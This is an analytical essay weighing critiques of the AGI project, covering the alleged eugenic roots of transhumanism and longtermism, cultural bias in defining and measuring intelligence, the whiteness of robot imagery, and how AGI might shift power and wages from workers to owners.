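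In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote in an email to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* quotes much the same text as Torres, and Bostrom has never denied writing it.

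In *Apology for an Old Email*, published in January 2023, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now". He said only that he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups and would leave that debate to others. Torres thinks this shows that he still believes what he wrote in 1996. That is possible, but he could decline to reject the claim without believing it. Oxford University investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. But the university was judging an employee's character, and its finding doesn't settle whether he should have rejected the claim outright.

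### The rest of the evidence for prejudice

One man's email can't show that a movement is prejudiced, and Torres has collected many other examples. They vary a lot in quality.

One of the better examples is a leaked email from Scott Alexander, a blogger widely admired among rationalists. He wrote that "human biodiversity", the theory that genes explain differences between groups of people in traits such as intelligence, was "probably partially correct", and asked the recipient never to repeat it. Anders Sandberg, a long-standing colleague of Bostrom's, co-wrote a chapter that took figures on IQ and poverty from *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book whose co-author Charles Murray is widely accused of scientific racism. Torres also found an Extropian on the old mailing list who wrote in favour of separating the white and black races, though some others there objected.

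Other examples are weaker evidence. In 2019 Yudkowsky tweeted with alarm that IQs seemed to be falling in Norway, but he said in the same tweet that immigration and dysgenic reproduction were not the cause. Torres also cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in a 1985 book that it can be right to kill some severely disabled newborns. Many people find this appalling, and disabled people have good reason to. But Singer's claim is about children already born, not about which traits the next generation should inherit, so calling it eugenics stretches the word.

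Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, says the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people's potential value. An IQ earned points only if it was above 120, and a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points. According to Globaia's digest, people who worked on poverty or climate change scored low and people who worked on AI scored highest. If the Centre had used such scores to hand out money or jobs, a belief about intelligence would have had practical consequences. But Cremer describes only a trial, and her account doesn't show that the system went any further.

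Torres says that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds these views, and claims only that influential members express, promote or tolerate them. Even toleration has had limits, since the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's email as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible", according to *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A collection of quotations can't show whether these prejudices are more common in the movements than among, for example, professors or bankers. Finding that out would require a survey of comparable groups.

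### The harm that follows

Gebru and Torres think people who set out to build a machine that can do anything will build an unsafe one. Engineers can test a program that reads chest X-rays on X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed, but nobody can write such a test for every possible use of a system that also gives legal advice, writes code and comforts the lonely. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build narrow systems with a defined purpose.

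They also point to the energy these large models consume and to datasets too big to document properly, and argue that both harm marginalised groups most. In their view, companies that describe their products as if they were people can avoid blame for what the products do. Talking about future catastrophe also lets companies present themselves as safety organisations while they release unsafe products and gather power.

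The point about testing is a good one, but testers can still check a general system for particular dangers, such as helping to make biological weapons, even if they can't check everything. More importantly for the argument about descent, none of these objections depends on a connection between AGI and eugenics.

### The replies

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan objects mainly to grouping different ideologies under one label. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who built AGI with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, so he wants an indefinite pause, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. They can only have this argument because they agree on a lot: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligent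 beings descended from us should spread to the stars.

Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders follow debates in Silicon Valley, but says Torres treats the premises of a debate as if they were a single doctrine. Brennan compares using the acronym to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what Republicans and Democrats share, since both want citizens to vote and to be free to criticise their rulers, but it would be a terrible guide to how either party will vote on taxes.

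This is a strong objection to using TESCREAL to predict what people will do. If the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down the AI laboratories, and Andreessen, who wants to fund more of them, we learn very little about someone's policy on AI from knowing that it applies to them. Torres answers that the two camps want much the same utopia and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That may be true of these two men, but it is a major disagreement, and anyone deciding whether to allow a new laboratory will care more about it than about the utopia they share.

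Brennan also thinks Torres gives too much weight to thought experiments. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan says philosophers argue about repugnant cases like this all the time, and hardly anyone acts on them. People who worry about AI also don't usually rely on a tiny chance of a huge disaster, since most expect very powerful AI well before 2100. Large effective altruist funders still support charities that help people alive today.

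Finally, Brennan attacks Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation and to end economic growth. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children reached the age of 15, compared with 96% now, and that premature babies depend on machines to stay alive. This is a fair challenge to Torres's programme, but it doesn't answer the argument about eugenics, because Torres could be wrong about growth and still be right about Huxley. Brennan barely discusses whether the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics.

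In *Against TESCREALISM*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, disputes the link to eugenics. He imagines an opponent of democracy who groups democracy, fascism and communism together as "Demotism" and then points to the millions killed by Demotists. The example is meant to show that anyone can discredit anything by choosing a suitable category. Adelstein says effective altruism comes from the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, not from eugenicists. He mocks the idea that eugenics passes from one movement to the next like a virus, asking whether he would be a eugenicist if his great-great-grandfather had been one. He adds that the political philosopher John Rawls also supported eugenics, but that nobody rejects Rawls's theory of justice for that reason.

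Adelstein is right about Rawls, but the Demotism comparison is unfair, because many leading transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists shared offices, mailing lists and funders, which fascists and democrats did not. His best examples are people at the edges of the bundle, such as Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both space colonisation and the creation of digital minds. A critic who claims that everyone in the bundle wants a cosmic utopia is wrong about Tomasik.

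A different complaint comes from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, argue that Gebru and Torres explain the politics of technology in the style of a conspiracy theory, with hidden elites behind a toxic creed. Hughes and Sennesh share the pair's dislike of many billionaires, but they say the pair leave out the progressive wing that every movement in the TESCREAL bundle has had, and they want the left to have a futurism of its own. Hughes and Sennesh were still arguing against the acronym in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

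"Conspiracy" is the wrong word for the connections Gebru and Torres describe. Conspirators know what they are doing, but Gebru and Torres say that many people in the race to AGI don't realise how close they are to these ideas. The connections are also mostly public. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case about the missing progressives, because a history that runs only from Huxley to Bostrom to the billionaires leaves them out and so makes the tradition look right-leaning.

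Defenders of Gebru and Torres can also say that parts of these communities openly support liberal eugenics. In his apology, Bostrom said that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but that he favoured wide parental choice over embryos, including some choices that go beyond preventing disease. A commenter on Adelstein's post asked what was wrong with "positive, voluntaryist eugenics anyway". *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but concedes that some longtermist proposals could make inequality worse.

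### When a bad origin matters

Rejecting a belief only because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Chemistry's origins in alchemy, for example, don't discredit it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own warnings about false utopias to early and mid-twentieth-century Christian debates about the end of the world, but that origin doesn't refute the warnings either.

Origins can still matter. To show that they matter here, critics need to show that ideas passed from eugenicists to the people now building AGI (*transmission*), that what was wrong with eugenics survived in those ideas (*retention*), and that what survived changes what people now build or fund (*present effect*).

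Statistics is a useful test because its ties to eugenics are closer than any in the history of AGI. The same men built both subjects, so the connection doesn't rest on shared offices or mailing lists. Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and he developed the ideas of correlation and regression largely to study heredity. Karl Pearson, who gave the correlation coefficient its modern form, became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. Ronald Fisher, whose methods underlie the design of modern experiments, later held the same chair.

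AI research certainly inherited statistical methods from eugenicists, but those methods mostly don't carry eugenic ideas with them. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities vary together, and a eugenicist and a cancer researcher will get the same number from the same data. Gebru herself helped expose racial bias in facial analysis software by comparing its error rates across groups of people, and the fact that eugenicists developed much of statistics doesn't make her result suspect. Where scientists did go on using these methods to rank races, we can object to the ranking without giving up the methods.

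The aims of eugenics could survive more easily in transhumanism than in statistics, because transhumanism includes a view of what people should become and a statistical formula doesn't. But the evidence that those aims reached the pursuit of AGI through transhumanism is mixed. It is good for Goertzel and for Bostrom's circle, but weaker for the AI industry as a whole, because researchers had an older source for the same ambition. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and Huxley's essay came out a year after the workshop. Gebru replies that scholars have found eugenicist undertones in the work of the field's founders too. If so, that is a separate line of descent from eugenics, which doesn't run through the seven movements.

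Whether anything objectionable survives from eugenics depends on what was wrong with it. If the problem was state coercion, transhumanists mostly reject that. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, largely written by Bostrom, condemns both the coercion and the "racialist and classist assumptions" of the old programmes. If the problem was racial prejudice, some prominent people kept it, and nobody knows how many others did. If the problem was the aim of improving inherited traits, Bostrom and others have openly kept it.

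That last aim is controversial but not obviously wicked. Many countries already let couples using IVF screen their embryos for fatal diseases. Fewer people would be comfortable with couples choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Torres argues that such choices would soon stop being voluntary, which is plausible, because once most parents at a school had selected for intelligence, the others might feel they had to do the same. This is a good argument against selecting embryos for intelligence, but it doesn't depend on any historical link to Galton.

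Eugenics concerns human reproduction, and a company that trains a language model isn't controlling anyone's heredity. Critics have to widen the term to apply it to AGI, so that it covers the replacement of people by superior machines or the habit of ranking minds by intelligence. Goertzel does hope for successors to humanity, but Amodei and Altman mostly promise cures, money and free time to people alive today.

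The case is weakest on how these roots affect AI today. The DAIR summary says that prejudice persists in the movement to build AGI "as a result" of its roots, and that this leads to harmful systems. But a company whose leaders had never read Bostrom and only wanted to sell a better search engine would train its models on the same web pages. Those models would pick up the same biases and use about as much electricity. To show that the roots make a difference, critics would need to find decisions that such a company wouldn't have made. Cremer's scoring system is the closest example, but it comes from a charity, not an AI laboratory.

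## The claim that one culture's idea of intelligence is treated as universal

People who predict machines more intelligent than humans usually picture intelligence as a single scale. In the familiar account, which Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* summarizes, AI starts below humans, matches them when it becomes AGI, and then surpasses them as superintelligence. Critics object that minds can't be ranked this way. They argue that Europeans and Americans made the scale, put people like themselves at the top, and now treat it as a fact about minds in general. This objection would apply even to a laboratory whose ideas had no historical link to eugenics.

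### How people have used the scale

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) examines what people have used the idea of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He begins with Plato, who wanted a philosopher with a good memory and a quick mind to be king. Plato's pupil Aristotle thought that those with more reason should rule those with less, and used this to justify slavery and the rule of men over women. For much of the next two thousand years, Cave says, Europeans valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed power by birth or divine right. Aristotle's argument became popular again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talented rulers instead of hereditary ones and colonial powers wanted to justify governing other peoples. Nineteenth-century scientists then took measurements, first of skulls, to support a ranking they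 already believed in.

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together the first modern intelligence test, a set of short tasks to find children who needed special teaching. American psychologists, several of them active eugenicists, turned it into a scale for everybody. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford-Binet test in 1916, predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". The US Army tested 1.75 million recruits during the First World War, and Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that placed "Nordic" Americans at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had helped bring in stricter immigration laws. Eugenicists also used test scores to judge who was fit to have children, which put people with intellectual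 disabilities in particular danger.

Cave argues that the old associations still affect how people think about AI, though he doesn't think this history discredits all research on intelligence or want to abolish the word. The best evidence he offers is about who enters the field. A 2015 study found fewer women and African Americans in academic disciplines whose members put a high value on raw brilliance. Computer science was one of these disciplines. Cave suggests that AI leaders who keep praising intelligence will make this worse. That is plausible, but the study found a correlation in universities, so it doesn't show how speeches by leaders like Altman affect who applies for jobs.

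Cave also suggests that people who grew up with the idea that the clever are entitled to rule fear superintelligence because they expect cleverer machines to rule them. In his view, affluent white men worry most because they have the most to lose. Even if he is right about the psychology, the fear could still be justified. A machine that plans better than we do and has different goals would be dangerous to people whether or not they believed that the clever should rule.

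He has a stronger case against the 2014 claim by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". This is false unless "intelligence" also covers courage, kindness and hard work. But a defender of AI doesn't need to claim that much. Amodei's case for AI in biology, for example, requires only that researchers there are short of good ideas, and he lists several other things that hold progress back.

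### Choosing what to measure

The main evidence for a single scale of intelligence is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman named the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect the standard objections to it. Factor analysis, the statistical method used to find *g*, shows that a single cause could explain the pattern but doesn't rule out several overlapping ones. Standardised tests don't measure what a disabled person can do with ordinary help from other people. Critics have also complained for a century that psychologists can check intelligence tests only against other intelligence tests. This last objection goes too far, because the scores also predict how well people do at school and in other demanding mental work, as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence*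 (2007).

But *g* describes how people differ from one another, and machines needn't follow the same pattern. A program could consist of separate tricks for continuing number sequences, completing shapes and solving verbal analogies. Legg and Hutter say that such a program might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

Some AI researchers have borrowed from psychology anyway. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that starts from a leading psychological theory of human mental abilities and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". That standard is reasonable for office work, but it comes from a society with schools. A tracker who can follow an antelope across the Kalahari for a day might do badly on it, despite having a skill that few well-educated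 adults have.

The case that critics cite most often is weaker. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. For a definition of intelligence, they cited a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994 and signed by 52 experts. The statement defended IQ research during the controversy over *The Bell Curve* and defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. It also reported an average IQ of about 100 for white Americans and 85 for Black Americans, denied that the tests were biased against Black Americans, and left open whether genes had anything to do with the gap.

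The researchers were careless to cite such a statement without commenting on the rest of it, but the definition doesn't mention race, and GPT-4 would have given the same answers without the citation. Legg and Hutter had quoted the same definition in 2007 as a fairly mainstream view. Even two leading critics of the idea, Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal, quote Gottfredson's phrase "general mental capability" when they explain what people mean by intelligence. The citation would be more damaging if the researchers had relied on the statement's claims about race, or if those claims had affected their choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to the literature on human testing, so a deep influence seems unlikely. The AI researcher François Chollet had already raised a more serious problem in 2019,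 when he argued that high scores on such tasks may show only skills that a system has learned from enough training data.

Other choices in defining intelligence matter more than that citation. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Those models were poor at arithmetic and often got facts wrong, so, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, the pair were treating arithmetic and factual accuracy as less important. Most definitions also compare a machine with one person, although people do much of their thinking in groups. A machine might be better at diagnosis than any surgeon but worse than a hospital's staff working together. Bostrom is an exception, because he includes what humanity can do collectively.

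In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to earn $100 billion in profit. By that test, a system that cured malaria but made no profit would not count as AGI. However, the clause is poor evidence of what either company thinks intelligence is, because they needed a figure that lawyers could apply to a contract.

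### A formula for any mind

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter wanted a definition that would work for people, dogs and robots without favouring any culture. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

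- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game of chess. It sends the agent observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
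- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Sigma$ means that we add up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it does well in only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. A simple program that learns a little in almost every environment would score higher. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score very well, since so much of the human brain handles information from human senses. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment.

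Legg and Hutter have to choose how to weight the environments, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. They give simple environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The table uses two agents and two environments to show how much can depend on the weights.

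| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.725 |

With the first pair of weights, A's score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, and A is the more intelligent agent. If we swap the weights, B is the more intelligent agent, though neither agent has changed. A scores higher than B only if environment 1 gets more than 60% of the weight.

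Something similar could happen with the real formula, because the length of a program depends on the reference computer, just as a recipe is shorter if the cook already knows how to make a white sauce. Suppose that on one computer the program for environment 1 is one bit shorter than the program for environment 2. Environment 1 then gets two-thirds of their combined weight, and A wins by 0.667 to 0.6. If the program for environment 1 is instead one bit longer on another computer, B wins by 0.7 to 0.433. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can alter the ranking. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the reference computer is simple, but they say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

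This shows that the scale isn't fully objective, but it doesn't show that it is Western. Nobody has shown that one reference computer favours Europeans and another favours the Kalahari tracker. Legg and Hutter make a more important value judgement earlier, when they equate intelligence with success at getting rewards, whatever the rewards are for. A machine that turned everything into paper clips could score as highly as one that cured malaria. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would like us to consider a broader idea of intelligence that includes working out which goals are worth pursuing, which many people would call wisdom. But anyone who built a machine with this broader intelligence would have to train it on somebody's judgement about what is worthwhile, and that would make it even harder to keep one culture's values out.

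The builders also have a good reply that doesn't depend on weights. If a third agent, C, scores 0.95 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, it beats both A and B whatever the weights are. In the same way, a machine that did better than the best people at every task on a list would be superhuman at those tasks. We could say so without ranking people, just as we can say that a crane lifts more than any person without concluding that strong people matter more than weak ones.

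Somebody still has to write the list, though, and the reply fails when a machine is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, which is when people argue most about whether AGI has arrived. The critics' argument also has a gap. Valuing cooking and comforting the sick above mathematics would not make a machine that could design a new virus less dangerous, or one that could do an accountant's job less likely to replace her.

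### White robots

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argue that the English-speaking West pictures intelligent machines as white, in both colour and race. They describe an experiment in which researchers tinted photographs of Nao, a humanoid robot, to match different human skin tones and asked people its race. Between 53% and 70% gave the race that matched the tint, and 7% to 20% said race didn't apply. When Cave and Dihal searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence robot" in April 2020, most of the top results showed robots that were white, looked like white people, or both. White actors played the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants in *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*.

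Cave and Dihal suggest that white people associate intelligence, professional work and power with themselves, and so portray any machine that has all three as white. They think this applies especially to general intelligence, because white Western thinkers have long presented their own thought as universal and everyone else's as local. They find it insufficient to say that white designers and directors make machines in their own image, because the same film industry has often made its aliens look East Asian or Caribbean. They also suggest that robot servants appeal to a white fantasy of a life of ease without the women of colour who now do much of the cleaning.

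Cave and Dihal acknowledge that their methods are interpretive. They have good evidence that the images skew white, but much less for their explanation of why. White plastic on a robot may have no racial meaning, just as it has none on a fridge. According to one study they quote, most humanlike robots have "Asian or Caucasian" features, which only partly fits their argument.

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asked for more attention to gender and to the many ways in which intelligent machines can be white. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that white-looking machines can play all sorts of roles, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. *Ex Machina* supports this claim, because its other main android is a silent servant played by an actress of Japanese descent. But the reply makes their theory harder to test, since both white robots and non-white robots in stereotyped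 roles now count in its favour. To test it, someone would have to count the roles across a large sample of films.

Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) replies that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not white oppression. This describes the software fairly, but Cave and Dihal were writing about how people imagine and portray AI. Their evidence reveals little about what AI's builders plan. Many people now use AI through a text box with no face, and a cure for cancer would work equally well if it had been advertised with a picture of a white plastic robot.

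### Whose good life?

The builders describe a good life loosely enough to suit many people. Almost everyone has a family, and people of any faith can enjoy the lakes Altman mentions. Zuckerberg would let each person decide what a good life is. But the typical person in these essays is an individual who pursues their own projects with help from a personal AI. The builders say much less about people who live mainly as members of a congregation, a clan or a village, or who think they owe something to God or to their ancestors. Amodei does mention religion in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but only to warn against thinking about technology in religious terms. Bostrom leaves more room for religion, since his point that a robot can't go to a friend's wedding in your place applies equally to keeping the Sabbath.

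Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "technology is universalist", regardless of anyone's race or religion. But a technology can be open to everyone and still suit some ways of life much better than others. For example, a town full of motorways is a bad place for people who walk, even though anyone can ride in a car.

Amodei comes closest to discussing people who don't want the future he describes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he worries about an "opt-out problem", in which some people refuse the benefits of AI as others refuse vaccines. He thinks it would be wrong to force them and hopes that a better understanding of science will help. That is sensible if someone is turning down a cancer drug because of a false rumour. But when an Amish community discusses how a new machine would affect family life and decides against it, learning more science won't necessarily change anyone's mind,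 because they may already understand the machine and value something else more.

Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a view of ethics that would take the Amish more seriously. He argues that there are many values, that how we reach a decision matters as well as the outcome, and that taking part in decisions is itself central to human well-being. On this view, a future where everyone was healthy and rich would still lack something if only a few companies had chosen it.

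The visions are least universal in their assumptions about growth. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die". *Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will "saturate the matter and energy in its midst" and spread out from Earth. Davis sees in this a secular religion for billionaires who want to live for ever, but that claim about motives is hard to prove. A simpler objection is that Kurzweil describes expansion as if it followed from the nature of minds, when plenty of intelligent people have wanted less. Buddhist monks, for example, try to give up craving, and Franciscans take a vow of poverty.

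A monk can refuse a new drug and leave it for his neighbours, but he can't opt out if someone turns the solar system into computers. Most cases fall in between. Nobody has to use AI on a farm, for instance, but a village that refuses it may no longer be able to sell its grain at a price it can live on.

The builders' case is strongest on health and drudgery. Parents of any religion want their child to recover from malaria, and few people anywhere want to carry water for miles. It doesn't matter much that the people making these promises are mostly rich Americans. Surgeons in Boston made ether famous as an anaesthetic in 1846, and patients all over the world soon wanted it. But wanting a cure for malaria doesn't commit anyone to wanting a population of 50 billion or digital successors who spread through the galaxy, so the builders need separate arguments for those.

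## The claim that the visions take the side of owners against workers

Almost everyone would gain from a cure for malaria, but when a machine does a job more cheaply than the person who now makes a living from it, the employer gains at the worker's expense. Some critics on the left take the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter literally. They argue that if the company wants machines that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", it will have succeeded once employers no longer need most of the people they pay.

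### What OpenAI's definition shows about its aims

A machine can outperform people without replacing them. Calculators add faster than any accountant, but adding was only a small part of an accountant's job. The systems in OpenAI's definition would be closer to substitutes for workers, because they would be "highly autonomous" and could do most paid work. An employer who could rent one for less than a worker's salary would have an obvious reason to do so.

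It is harder to tell whether OpenAI wants this to happen. In the same charter, it promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) sets out five principles for the company and doesn't define AGI. If replacing workers were the whole point, OpenAI would probably be more careful about its wording, although a company can also change how it describes a product without changing the product.

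More recently, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want." But the first of their three current goals is to build an automated AI researcher, and they think AI may be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028.

Amodei calls lasting job losses "undesirable and dangerous" and says that Anthropic helps customers do more with their existing staff instead of only cutting costs. He also thinks such losses may be unavoidable with a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. These views are consistent. But many critics are complaining about whose interests the machines will serve, and the builders' good intentions don't resolve that complaint.

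### The argument with Marx and without him

Karl Marx thought factory owners bought machines partly to employ fewer people and partly to control the remaining workers, who knew that unemployed people were waiting to take their jobs. He called machinery "dead labour", meaning past work stored in equipment that the workers do not own.

Matteo Pasquinelli applies this idea to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). He argues that engineers have usually automated a job by copying the way workers had already divided it up. Babbage, for example, got the idea for his calculating engines partly from a French project in which dozens of people with little mathematical training produced tables by doing simple sums. In the same way, a language model turns the work of millions of writers and programmers into equipment that a company owns.

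People who aren't Marxists can accept much of this. *The AI Pledge for Humanity* also says that AI was built on everyone's labour, but concludes that everyone should get an unconditional income, not that workers should own the machines.

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff go further and argue that AGI might replace workers even as a source of profit. Marxists have traditionally held that profit comes only from human labour, so an economy without workers should have no profits. If AGI could also produce profit, capitalism could continue without human workers, who would be surplus. This argument depends heavily on Marx's theory of value, which few economists accept. But the worry doesn't require the theory, because an owner who can get the work done by a machine doesn't have to reach an agreement with a worker.

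In *The Dead Labour of Thought* (Communis, 2026), a talk given at a Marxist conference, the critical theorist Alberto Toscano suggests that an industry that needs gigantic investments and promises to automate away most jobs is bound to turn to the state as its "ultimate guarantor". But a government can also side with voters who have lost their jobs and tax the industry heavily.

The non-Marxist version of the argument holds that ordinary people have had some say in how their societies are run partly because the powerful needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines can do the work and the fighting, and the taxes come from the companies that own the machines, the powerful have less reason to listen to everyone else. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil can neglect their citizens. Norway,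 the obvious counterexample, was a stable democracy long before it found oil. If the analogy holds, it matters a great deal whether a country has good institutions before the money from AI arrives.

Altman accepts a good part of this argument. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), an essay on his website, he predicted that "even more power will shift from labor to capital" and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. At a seminar the next year, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he said that about half of Americans own no shares or land. So he and his critics both expect power to shift toward capital, but they disagree about whether a policy like his could make up for it.

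Owners can also gain before machines replace any workers, because an investor who expects a machine to do most paid work will pay a lot for a share of it today. Like O'Sullivan, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks that the promise of AGI attracts investment, and adds that this favours companies that already control the data and computing power.

### How a machine caps a wage

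Suppose a translator earns $200 a day by translating 2,000 words at 10 cents a word. Then a company starts selling a program that does the whole job equally well for one cent a word. No client will now pay her more than one cent a word, so even if she keeps every client, her pay for the same day's work falls by 90%, to $20.

Now suppose the program can only write a first draft, which she has to correct. She corrects 8,000 words a day and pays one cent a word for the drafts. The table shows how her earnings change.

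| | Words a day | Price per word | Cost of drafts per word | Her earnings per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 2,000 | 10 cents | None | $200 |
| Machine does the whole job | 2,000 | 1 cent | None | $20 |
| Machine drafts, price holds | 8,000 | 10 cents | 1 cent | $720 |
| Machine drafts, price falls | 8,000 | 3.5 cents | 1 cent | $200 |

If the work requires both the translator and the program, her pay can more than triple. But other translators have the same program, and competition will push the price down. At 3.5 cents a word she earns the same as before, and translators can all stay fully employed only if clients order four times as many words. They might, since many companies don't translate their manuals. Demand is less likely to grow that much in other trades. People might want four times as much legal advice if it were cheap, but lower prices won't quadruple the number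 of funerals.

She also does well only as long as the drafts need correcting. The word "most" in OpenAI's definition therefore matters. If machines outperform people at 80% of tasks and the other 20% are still essential, people who do those tasks could become very well paid. If machines outperform people at everything, and do it cheaply, the only protected jobs are those where the customer wants a human. The cap also depends on what a machine costs to run. If computing power stayed scarce, it might be too expensive to use for routine translation.

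The same reasoning applies to strikes. Suppose 100 translators do all the work of an agency that earns $50,000 a day, so a strike by all of them costs it $50,000 a day. Later, machines do 90% of the work unaided and ten translators do the rest. If those ten walk out, the agency loses only $5,000 a day and can hold out for much longer. But if the ten have to approve every text before it goes to a client, their strike again costs the agency $50,000 a day, and each of them has ten times as much power as before.

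In American ports, shipping containers did away with most of the work of loading ships by hand decades ago, but the remaining dockworkers can still stop trade. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them shut the East and Gulf Coast ports for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. They also demanded limits on automation, which suggests they didn't expect to keep that power if the machines improved.

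### The arithmetic of Altman's dividend

Altman's 2021 essay contains the most detailed remedy any of the builders has offered. He suggested an American Equity Fund. Every year, large companies would hand over new shares equal to 2.5% of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would then share out everything it received among all adult citizens. He estimated what each of them would get after ten years:

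1. US companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double, to $160 trillion in total.
2. He assumed that the new tax would knock 15% off that, leaving $136 trillion.
3. A tax of 2.5% on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
4. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each, which he gave as about $13,500.

For comparison, the US poverty line for a person living alone was $12,880 in 2021. Altman argues that the money would buy much more because AI would make goods cheaper. That may be true of most goods, but his calculation assumes that land doubles in price, and a tenant would pay part of the dividend to a landlord.

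The payment of $13,500 after ten years also depends on faster growth, although Altman presents it as if it didn't. The tax would reach its full rate only after the economy had grown by 50%, which he says took 13 years in the period up to 2019.

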